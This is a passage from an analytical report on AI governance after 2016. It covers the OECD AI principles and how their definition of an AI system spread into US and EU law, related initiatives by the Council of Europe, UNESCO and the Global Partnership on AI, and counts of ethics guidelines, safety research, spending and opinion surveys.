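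It is less clear what the other ministers agreed to. According to Tsuchiya (2018), they accepted the proposal for a "non-regulatory and non-binding" framework. The Japan Times' *Japan pushes basic AI rules at G-7 tech meeting* (2016) reported only that Takaichi's call for further discussion had general support. The ministers' joint declaration, G7 (2016), mentions AI once, in a list of emerging technologies whose development they wanted to encourage.

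The IEEE, a professional body for engineers whose standards include Wi-Fi, launched an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems the same month. According to Newman's *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2017), the IEEE wanted to get beyond "both the fear and the uncritical admiration" of such technology. The first draft of its guidance, published that December, had a section on the safety of AGI and superintelligence. The IEEE's experts warned that safety might be hard to add to very capable systems later.

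The United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute, which studies crime prevention, planned a centre on AI and robotics in The Hague. It did not sign the agreement to open the centre until September 2017, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Society*.

At the end of 2016, this case rated "inquiry" on the four-level scale because IEEE committees had studied the risks and published a draft. It would have rated only "statement" based on governments alone.

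### How the OECD wrote its principles

In May 2018 the OECD's digital economy committee decided to convene a group of experts to work out principles for AI. Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister, chaired the group, which had more than 50 members. The OECD's list of participants includes delegates from 23 countries and representatives of IBM, Microsoft, trade unions and the Electronic Privacy Information Center. Jack Clark of OpenAI and Verity Harding of DeepMind also took part. The non-members Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates sent people, but nobody from China took part.

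The group met four times in less than five months, in Paris, Massachusetts and Dubai. Its last meeting ended on 9 February 2019, five days before OpenAI announced GPT-2. The OECD's committee turned the group's work into a draft in March, and ministers adopted it on 22 May.

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) sets out five principles. AI should benefit people and the planet. The people who build and run AI systems should respect human rights and fairness. They should also be open enough about a system that someone it harms can challenge the result. AI systems should be robust, secure and safe, and the people responsible for them should be accountable for how they work. The document also recommends that governments fund research, support access to data and computing, adapt their rules, prepare workers and cooperate with each other.

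The principle on robustness, security and safety has three parts:

- Throughout its life, a system should work properly and pose no "unreasonable safety risk". This applies in normal use, in foreseeable use or misuse, and in other adverse conditions.
- The people who build and run the system should be able to trace its data, processes and decisions, so that somebody can later analyse what it did and answer questions about it.
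- They should manage risks systematically and continuously at each stage, from design to operation. The risks include those to privacy, digital security and safety, as well as bias.

The Uber crash of March 2018 is a useful test of the OECD's wording. Uber fell short on the first part because its software was not designed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, which was foreseeable, and on the third because it had no formal safety plan, though its detailed log largely satisfied the second. The crash investigators found much the same faults, so the principle has some substance. But it would have given nobody the power to stop Uber's tests, and the OECD did not define "unreasonable", the word a company and a regulator would be most likely to argue about.

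The OECD also gave human control much less prominence than Japan had in 2016. The 2019 text mentions a "capacity for human determination" as one example of a safeguard for human rights, but has no separate principle on control. In May 2024 the OECD added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.

### Who adhered, and to what

The OECD (2019) announced that 42 countries had signed up to its AI principles: its 36 members, including the United States, plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. The list did not include China, India, Russia or any African country.

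A month later, leaders of the Group of Twenty (G20) welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the OECD's at their Osaka summit. The G20 includes China, India, Russia and South Africa. It supported the five principles but only took note of the recommendations to governments. China thus endorsed the wording on safety without joining the OECD's arrangements for following up on the principles.

Those arrangements are fairly weak. The OECD can adopt "decisions", which legally bind its members, but it chose a "recommendation", which does not. The OECD says that recommendations have "great moral force" and that it expects governments to do their utmost to carry them out. Governments that do not intend to do so usually abstain. The OECD's committee had to report on progress within five years, but no court could hear a complaint and nobody could impose a fine.

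The OECD pointed out that its non-binding privacy guidelines underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia. This precedent suggests that non-binding principles can influence law, but slowly. The guidelines date from 1980, and the EU did not adopt its first general data protection law until 1995.

### The Global Partnership, the Council of Europe and UNESCO

Three other international efforts followed between 2019 and 2021, each with a different membership.

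| Initiative | Who took part | Notable absences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Council of Europe committee, 2019 to 2021 | 47 European states, with the United States, Canada and Japan among the observers | China, India |
| Global Partnership on AI, launched June 2020 | 14 countries and the EU at the start, including the United States and India | China, Russia, all of Africa |
| UNESCO recommendation, November 2021 | 193 states, including China and Russia | The United States, Israel |

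The Global Partnership on AI began in 2018 as a Franco-Canadian plan for an international panel modelled on the UN's climate panel, which regularly tells governments what scientists know. The United States was reluctant to join because it feared the plan would lead to burdensome regulation. When it did join, in 2020, its officials presented the partnership partly as an answer to China's use of AI. By then the plan had become a partnership of experts working on projects in areas such as responsible AI, data and the future of work. It had a secretariat at the OECD and centres in Montreal and Paris, but it did not produce regular scientific assessments like the climate panel's.

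In February 2019, ministers of the Council of Europe, the organisation best known for the European Convention on Human Rights, warned of "dangers for democratic societies" from machine-learning tools that can influence people's emotions and thoughts. That September they set up a committee to examine whether a treaty on AI was feasible. The committee decided that existing law left gaps, and in December 2021 it listed what a treaty might contain. A successor committee negotiated the text, which was ready in March 2024, within days of the EU's AI Act, according to *Regulating AI from Europe* (2025). The treaty covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but not national defence.

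UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, had the widest membership of the three, but the United States, which had most of the leading AI laboratories, was not a member from the end of 2018 until 2023. UNESCO's recommendation is more specific than the OECD's. It states that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and that people should not cede life and death decisions to machines.

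China accepted this text four years after its State Council had praised AI as a way to track the public's mood and maintain social stability, and it did not dismantle its surveillance systems afterwards. The term "mass surveillance" is reasonably clear, but UNESCO had no way to enforce the recommendation, and China risked little by accepting it.

The case rated "commitment" by the end of 2021 because the Global Partnership and the UN centre in The Hague had staff and money for work that included the risks of AI. The OECD's principles remain in use in 2026 in revised form, and the Council of Europe's treaty is open to countries outside Europe as well as its members. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025.

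### Can principles constrain anyone?

Critics usually object that almost anyone can agree to principles this general. Brent Mittelstadt, an Oxford philosopher, made this argument in 2019 by comparing AI with medicine. Doctors also have broad principles, but they share the aim of helping the patient, professional bodies can discipline them, and courts can hold them liable. AI developers had little of this. Two companies could both endorse "fairness" while meaning incompatible things by it, as in the dispute over the program that predicts reoffending.

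A 2018 experiment provides some support for this view. Researchers at North Carolina State University asked students and professional software developers how they would handle a series of ethical problems at work. They told some participants to consider the profession's code of ethics, and found no sign that this changed their answers. The study is only indirect evidence about governments, because it dealt with individuals and imagined situations, but it suggests that publishing a code is not enough to change what people do.

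Defenders of the OECD's approach can reply that principles let governments agree on wording when little is at stake, then use it in law when they need rules quickly. The OECD reports that the EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the UN use its definition of an AI system. The OECD has an interest in this claim, but much of it is easy to check by comparing the texts.

### One definition, from Paris to Brussels

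*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker et al., 2026) reviewed more than 80 policy documents and traced most official definitions back to the OECD. The OECD's experts had relied on Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, which describes an AI "agent" as something that perceives its surroundings and acts on them.

The 2019 definition describes a machine-based system that works towards objectives, produces an output and thereby influences an environment. Later texts changed each of these three main parts.

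| Text | Objectives | Outputs | Environment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OECD, May 2019 | Human-defined | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Real or virtual |
| US National AI Initiative Act, January 2021 | Human-defined | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Real or virtual |
| EU's proposed AI Act, April 2021 | Human-defined | Content, predictions, recommendations, decisions | Whatever the system interacts with |
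| OECD revision, November 2023 | Explicit or implicit | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | Physical or virtual |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Explicit or implicit | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | Physical or virtual |

Congress copied the OECD's sentence almost word for word. The act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024), also describes how AI works, closely following the OECD experts' own paper: the system perceives its environment, turns what it perceives into models, and uses the models to work out options. President Biden's order of October 2023, which required companies to report on their most powerful models, took its definition of AI from this act. Less than five years after the OECD adopted it in a non-binding text, the wording was part of an order that companies had to obey.

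The OECD and the EU influenced each other's definitions of AI. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission borrowed the OECD's phrase about human-defined objectives but added "content" to the outputs, which made it clearer that the definition covered systems that write text. The OECD added the same word two and a half years later, explaining that content was technically covered already and that it wanted its definition to align with rules under discussion in the EU and Japan. The EU's legislators also wanted alignment, as the European Commission's *Recital 12* calls for a definition "closely aligned" with the work of international organisations.

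The change to the objectives matters more for safety. The OECD dropped "human-defined" because a system can also acquire objectives in training. It gave the example of ChatGPT, which learns some of its objectives by imitating human writing and some from people's feedback. Read literally, the 2019 wording might not have covered a system pursuing a goal that it had picked up in training and nobody had chosen.

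The 2023 revision of the OECD's definition also requires that a system "infers" how to produce its outputs. For example, a bank's program might reject every applicant who earns less than €20,000 because an employee wrote that rule. The program makes decisions for a human-defined objective, so it arguably met the 2019 definition. The EU's AI Act doesn't cover it, because people wrote all its rules, but does cover a program that learned from past loans whom to reject.

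The OECD's text shaped binding law mainly by helping to settle which systems a law applies to. Its influence on what companies must do is less obvious. The AI Act's duties to manage risks and keep records resemble the OECD's safety principle, but they also resemble older EU product safety rules, and the Commission could draw on guidelines from its own expert group. There is little sign that the principles made any company change a product between 2019 and 2021, when no binding law backed them.

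Copying the OECD's definition also spread its weaknesses. Sun and colleagues found that the OECD never drew a stable line between an AI model and the system built around it. In 2019 its experts described a model as a representation of the system's environment, but in 2024 the OECD called it a core component of the system. The distinction mattered little in practice when one company usually built both, but the EU now gives different duties to the developers of each. It can also matter in criminal trials. A Chinese court convicted the developers of the chatbot app AlienChat of producing obscene material. It held them responsible rather than the developer of the underlying model because it found that the parts they had added had drawn out the obscene replies.

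## How much more was done after 2016: the counts

By the time the OECD adopted its principles in May 2019, companies, governments and professional bodies had published dozens of similar texts. Several groups of researchers have counted such texts, and those who covered the years before and after 2016 found far more from the later years. The size of the increase depends heavily on what they counted. Most of the texts are about ethics in general.

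### Eighty-four documents

The most useful count is *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) of ETH Zurich. They started from four web pages that listed AI ethics guidelines, then went through the first 200 Google results for each of six phrases, such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI". They also followed up references in the documents they found, and kept looking for new ones until 23 April 2019. They counted documents that were issued by an institution and took a position on how people ought to develop or use AI, but excluded laws, official standards and academic papers. They included only documents in the languages they could read, which were English, German, French, Italian and Greek.

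Jobin and colleagues found 84 documents and reported that 88% had come out after 2016, which leaves about ten from 2016 or earlier. Their published list confirms the ten, but eight of the 84 documents have no date, and the 88% figure counts all eight as later than 2016. Without them, the share is 66 out of 76, or 87%.

Ten documents came out in the six years from 2011 to 2016, or about 1.7 a year. The 66 dated documents from the later period came out in just under 28 months, or about 29 a year, which is about 17 times the earlier rate.

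The earliest document on the list is from April 2011, when a British research council, the EPSRC, published five principles for people who design, build and use robots. One was that designers should assure a robot's safety and security. A French research alliance published the next one in 2014, and two more documents appeared in 2015. The other six appeared in the nine weeks between 22 September and 24 November 2016. They include the founding tenets of the Partnership on AI, the White House report and its companion research plan.

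The increase therefore began in autumn 2016, and its first months fall in the early period when the counts are divided at the end of that year. Between January 2011 and August 2016, the rate was only 0.7 documents a year.

### The other collections

Researchers at the AI Ethics Lab in Boston kept a separate list. AI Ethics Lab (2020) put the number of published sets of principles at about 100 in May 2020. By the end of the year the list had 117 documents, all from 2015 to 2020, according to AI Index's *Ethical Challenges of AI Applications* (2021), a chapter of Stanford University's annual report on the state of AI. From highest to lowest, the yearly totals were 45 (in 2018), 28, 23, 17, 2 and 2. The two lowest almost certainly belong to 2015 and 2016. If so, the rate rose from two a year in those years to an average of about 28 a year from 2017 to 2020, a factor of 14.

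| Year | Jobin and colleagues | AI Ethics Lab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2011 | 1 | Not covered |
| 2012 | 0 | Not covered |
| 2013 | 0 | Not covered |
| 2014 | 1 | Not covered |
| 2015 | 2 | 2 |
| 2016 | 6 | 2 |
| 2017 | 24 | 17 to 28 |
| 2018 | 36 | 45 |
| 2019 | 6 (to 23 April) | 17 to 28 |
| 2020 | Not covered | 17 to 28 |
| No date | 8 | None |
| Total | 84 | 117 |

Both lists peak in 2018. Most of the organisations that wanted principles probably had them by then, and governments were starting to work on laws instead. The lists agree less on 2016, for which one has three times as many documents as the other.

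Two larger collections are of little use for comparing the two periods because neither includes anything from before 2016. *AI policy initiatives (2016-2020)* (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, 2020) lists about 350 initiatives, an average of 70 a year, but it includes anything that might contribute to policy, from draft laws to reports by campaign groups. *AI Ethics Global Document Collection* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2020) covers only documents from January 2016 to July 2019.

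The Council of Europe's database has grown quickly. The Council's *Graphical visualisation of the distribution of strategic and ethical frameworks* (2020) reports more than 300 texts in August 2020, and its later *Datavisualisation of AI initiatives* reports more than 450. Some of that growth came after 2021. Yannick Meneceur, who collected the data, lists 57 documents for 2022 alone, and classifies 37 of them as reports or studies and none as binding. One of the 57 is a European Parliament study of AI in fisheries, which counts as much toward the total as the proposed AI Act, listed under 2021.

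The OECD's online repository of national AI policies is the largest of the three. *Initiatives by 62 Governments According to the OECD.AI Website* analysed the repository as of 25 August 2022 and found 41 initiatives with "trust", "responsible", "inclusive" or "ethical" in the title, about 5% of the total, which implies roughly 800 initiatives altogether. The largest groups were national strategies and funding programmes. Governments enter their own policies, and some of the start dates are much older than any policy on AI, so counting entries by start date would make AI policy appear to begin decades too early. Italy listed a supercomputing centre whose parent organisation dates from 1969, and Belgium listed a nanoelectronics laboratory that began its research in 1984.

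### What distorts the counts

A web search in 2019 would find more documents from 2018 than from 2012, partly because old pages disappear. Jobin and colleagues cite one set of principles, from The Future Society, through an archived web page. Their Google searches found only two of the ten early documents. They found the other eight through lists of links and through references in later documents.

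The counts also depend on vocabulary. The documents from 2011 and 2014 are both about robotics, and few people would have called them "AI principles" at the time. AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, compiled an inventory of 167 guidelines. According to *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022), the inventory contains nothing from before 2013, so it omits the EPSRC's 2011 principles.

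The list of 84 also leaves out much of what governments did before 2017, including the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, the House of Commons report and the American policy on driverless cars. It has no documents from China in either period, which is unsurprising given the languages the researchers read.

None of this comes close to explaining the whole increase. The early rate would equal the later one only if institutions had published about 171 qualifying documents between 2011 and 2016 and Jobin and colleagues had missed about 160 of them. Even if they missed half of the early documents, the later rate was more than eight times the earlier one. The rate therefore clearly rose, but the factor of 17 could easily be too high.

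Double counting mostly inflates the later years, when organisations began to revise their texts. The 84 documents include three annual reports from the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, and two versions of the IEEE's guidance. Meneceur's list for 2022 includes the European Declaration on Digital Rights twice, once as a Commission document and once as an EU document. In the OECD's repository, Australia entered the same doctoral scholarships twice under slightly different names.

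Adding up the totals of several collections would count the best-known documents many times, because the collections can overlap heavily. Corrêa and colleagues combined AlgorithmWatch's 167 documents with 90 from another inventory, for a total of 257. They then added more from their own searches but ended up with 200, so they must have dropped at least 57 as duplicates or unsuitable.

The choice of definition can change a figure more than the passage of time does. The OECD itself placed 170 initiatives under its principles for trustworthy AI, four times as many as the search of titles found. Spending figures also depend on definitions, because a programme that mentions AI may include other costs, such as the price of the drone that will carry the AI. The AI Index (2021) reports that the Pentagon's budget request for 2021 included $5 billion for research programmes that mentioned AI, while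 the Pentagon's own figure for AI was $841 million.

### How many concern safety or security

Jobin and colleagues sorted the contents of the 84 documents under 11 principles. One of these, "non-maleficence", covers safety, security and the prevention of harm, and appears in 60 documents (71%). Transparency appears in 73 and fairness in 68. Corrêa and colleagues report that another review, by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard, found safety or security in 29 of 36 prominent documents (81%).

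These shares are generous, because a single sentence is enough for a document to count. The harms at issue in the 60 documents are mainly discrimination, privacy violations and bodily injury. Of these, only bodily injury is a safety matter in this report's sense of the word.

The footnotes in Jobin and colleagues' study cite 17 different documents that call for safety and security in general or mention bodily harm, cyberwarfare or malicious hacking. Four of these are among the ten from before 2017, 11 are later and two are undated. By this rough measure, the rate rose about sevenfold, from 0.7 to about 5 documents a year, much less than the increase for all ethics documents.

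The footnotes seem to give examples rather than a full list, so this figure is only a rough indication. They do not cite *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* for hacking, although that report is one of the 84 and hacking is one of its main subjects. The 2016 White House report is also missing from the 17. Jobin and colleagues analysed only its recommendations, and most of its discussion of safety was elsewhere in the text.

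The other databases are even less useful. Meneceur's spreadsheet records how often documents use each of 31 terms, including "safe" and "robustness" but not "security". Most of the frequencies are so low that they round to zero.

Even fewer documents discussed long-term risk. Corrêa and colleagues note that a review by the philosopher Thilo Hagendorff criticised the main guidelines for neglecting AGI safety and existential risk. The documents that did cover these subjects, such as the Asilomar principles and OpenAI's charter, mostly came from organisations whose founders were already worried about them. The growth in ethics documents is therefore poor evidence that concern about loss of control spread as quickly.

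### Strategies, laws and debates

National AI strategies are easier to count than principles. Canada published the first in 2017, and more than 30 other countries and regions had followed by December 2020, according to the AI Index. But the AI Index defines a strategy as a document that aims to support the development of AI, so the count mostly reflects ambition to develop AI, as South Korea's response to AlphaGo did.

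Politicians also talked about AI much more. In the Congress that sat in 2019 and 2020, 173 bills and laws mentioned AI, as did 70 committee reports and 243 reports by the Congressional Research Service. According to the AI Index, this was more than triple the total for the previous Congress, which sat in 2017 and 2018. Both Congresses sat after 2016, so attention in Washington kept rising within the later period, even after the number of new ethics documents had peaked.

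Few of the bills became law. The 2022 edition of the AI Index counted the laws containing the words "artificial intelligence" that 25 countries passed each year. The total rose from one in 2016 to 18 in 2021. This eighteenfold increase is close to the one for ethics documents, but it came later and concerns binding laws.

A count of laws that mention AI includes laws that don't restrict it, such as budgets that pay for AI research. If the count covers only national laws and starts in 2016, it also leaves out earlier state laws, such as Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars, which used the term "artificial intelligence" and defined it.

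### Research and money

Part of the increase in documents reflects the growth of AI. Researchers posted 5,478 AI papers to the main preprint server in 2015 and 34,736 in 2020, more than six times as many. The American government's spending on AI contracts also rose about sixfold, from $300 million to $1.8 billion, and most of the 2020 spending came from the Pentagon. Over the same period, the AI Ethics Lab's total rose from two documents to at least 17, or at least 8.5 times as many. Principles therefore multiplied somewhat faster than AI research, but the difference is much smaller than it appears from the raw counts.

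Research on ethics may not have kept up. A Brazilian team searched the titles of papers at leading AI and robotics conferences for ethical terms. The number of matches more than doubled after 2015, but the average per paper stayed low because the conferences were growing too. The search terms included "privacy", "security" and "fooling", which would match some papers on attacks. They did not include "safety", so *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* would not have counted.

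Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory made a better estimate by using software to identify papers on AI safety. It found about 30,000 from 2017 to 2022. The yearly number roughly quadrupled over that time, but safety made up only about 2% of all AI research. The Observatory's definition includes work on fairness and on explaining what models do, so the share on preventing accidents and misuse must be smaller.

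Spending on long-term safety grew faster. Sebastian Farquhar, a researcher in Oxford, estimated that the field's budget rose from less than $2 million in 2014 to about $9 million in 2017. The careers charity 80,000 Hours put spending on reducing catastrophic risks from AI at about $50 million in 2020, and estimated in 2022 that around 400 people worldwide worked directly on the problem.

The two estimates are based on different definitions of the field, and neither was audited. Together they suggest an increase of at least 25 times in six years, which is at least as steep as the rise in documents. But the starting point was tiny, and the 2020 total was still less than 3% of what the American government spent on AI contracts that year.

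### What researchers and the public thought

Surveys are the only direct evidence of what people believed. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an early survey of AI researchers and conference participants in 2012 and 2013. AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published machine-learning papers in 2016, and Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed a similar group in 2019. Surveys of the public include the European Commission's Eurobarometer polls, an American survey by Zhang and Allan Dafoe, and a Pew Research Center poll.

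| Survey | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 researchers and others, 31% of those asked | Long-run effect of human-level AI | About a one in three chance that it is bad or extremely bad |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 authors, 21% of those asked | Priority of safety research | About half wanted it higher |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 authors, 17% of those asked | Priority of safety research | 68% wanted it higher |
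| Eurobarometer, 2012 | About 27,000 people in the EU | Whether robots require careful management | 91% agreed |
| Eurobarometer, 2017 | About 28,000 people in the EU | Whether robots and AI require careful management | 88% agreed |
| Zhang and Dafoe, 2018 | 2,000 American adults | Whether robots or AI should be carefully managed | 82% agreed |
| Pew, 2021 | 10,260 American adults | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 37% more concerned than excited, 18% more excited |

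Support among researchers for more work on safety also rose between 2016 and 2019, but far less steeply than the document counts. Some of the rise could be due to differences in wording or in who replied, since around four in five of those contacted did not. The document counts are also an incomplete measure of concern. Many respondents to the earliest survey already saw a serious chance of a bad outcome in 2012 and 2013, but Jobin and colleagues found no ethics documents from those years.

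Public opinion changed little while the number of documents rose more than tenfold. In Eurobarometer surveys, about nine in ten Europeans said in 2012 that robots needed careful management, and about as many said the same of robots and AI in 2017. Hardly anyone would disagree with that, so the answers don't show whether people felt mild caution or real fear. The share with a positive general opinion of robots fell from 70% in 2012 to 61% in 2017, after AI had been added to the question. Companies and governments seem to have been responding to events in the field, and to each other, more than to any sudden alarm among voters.
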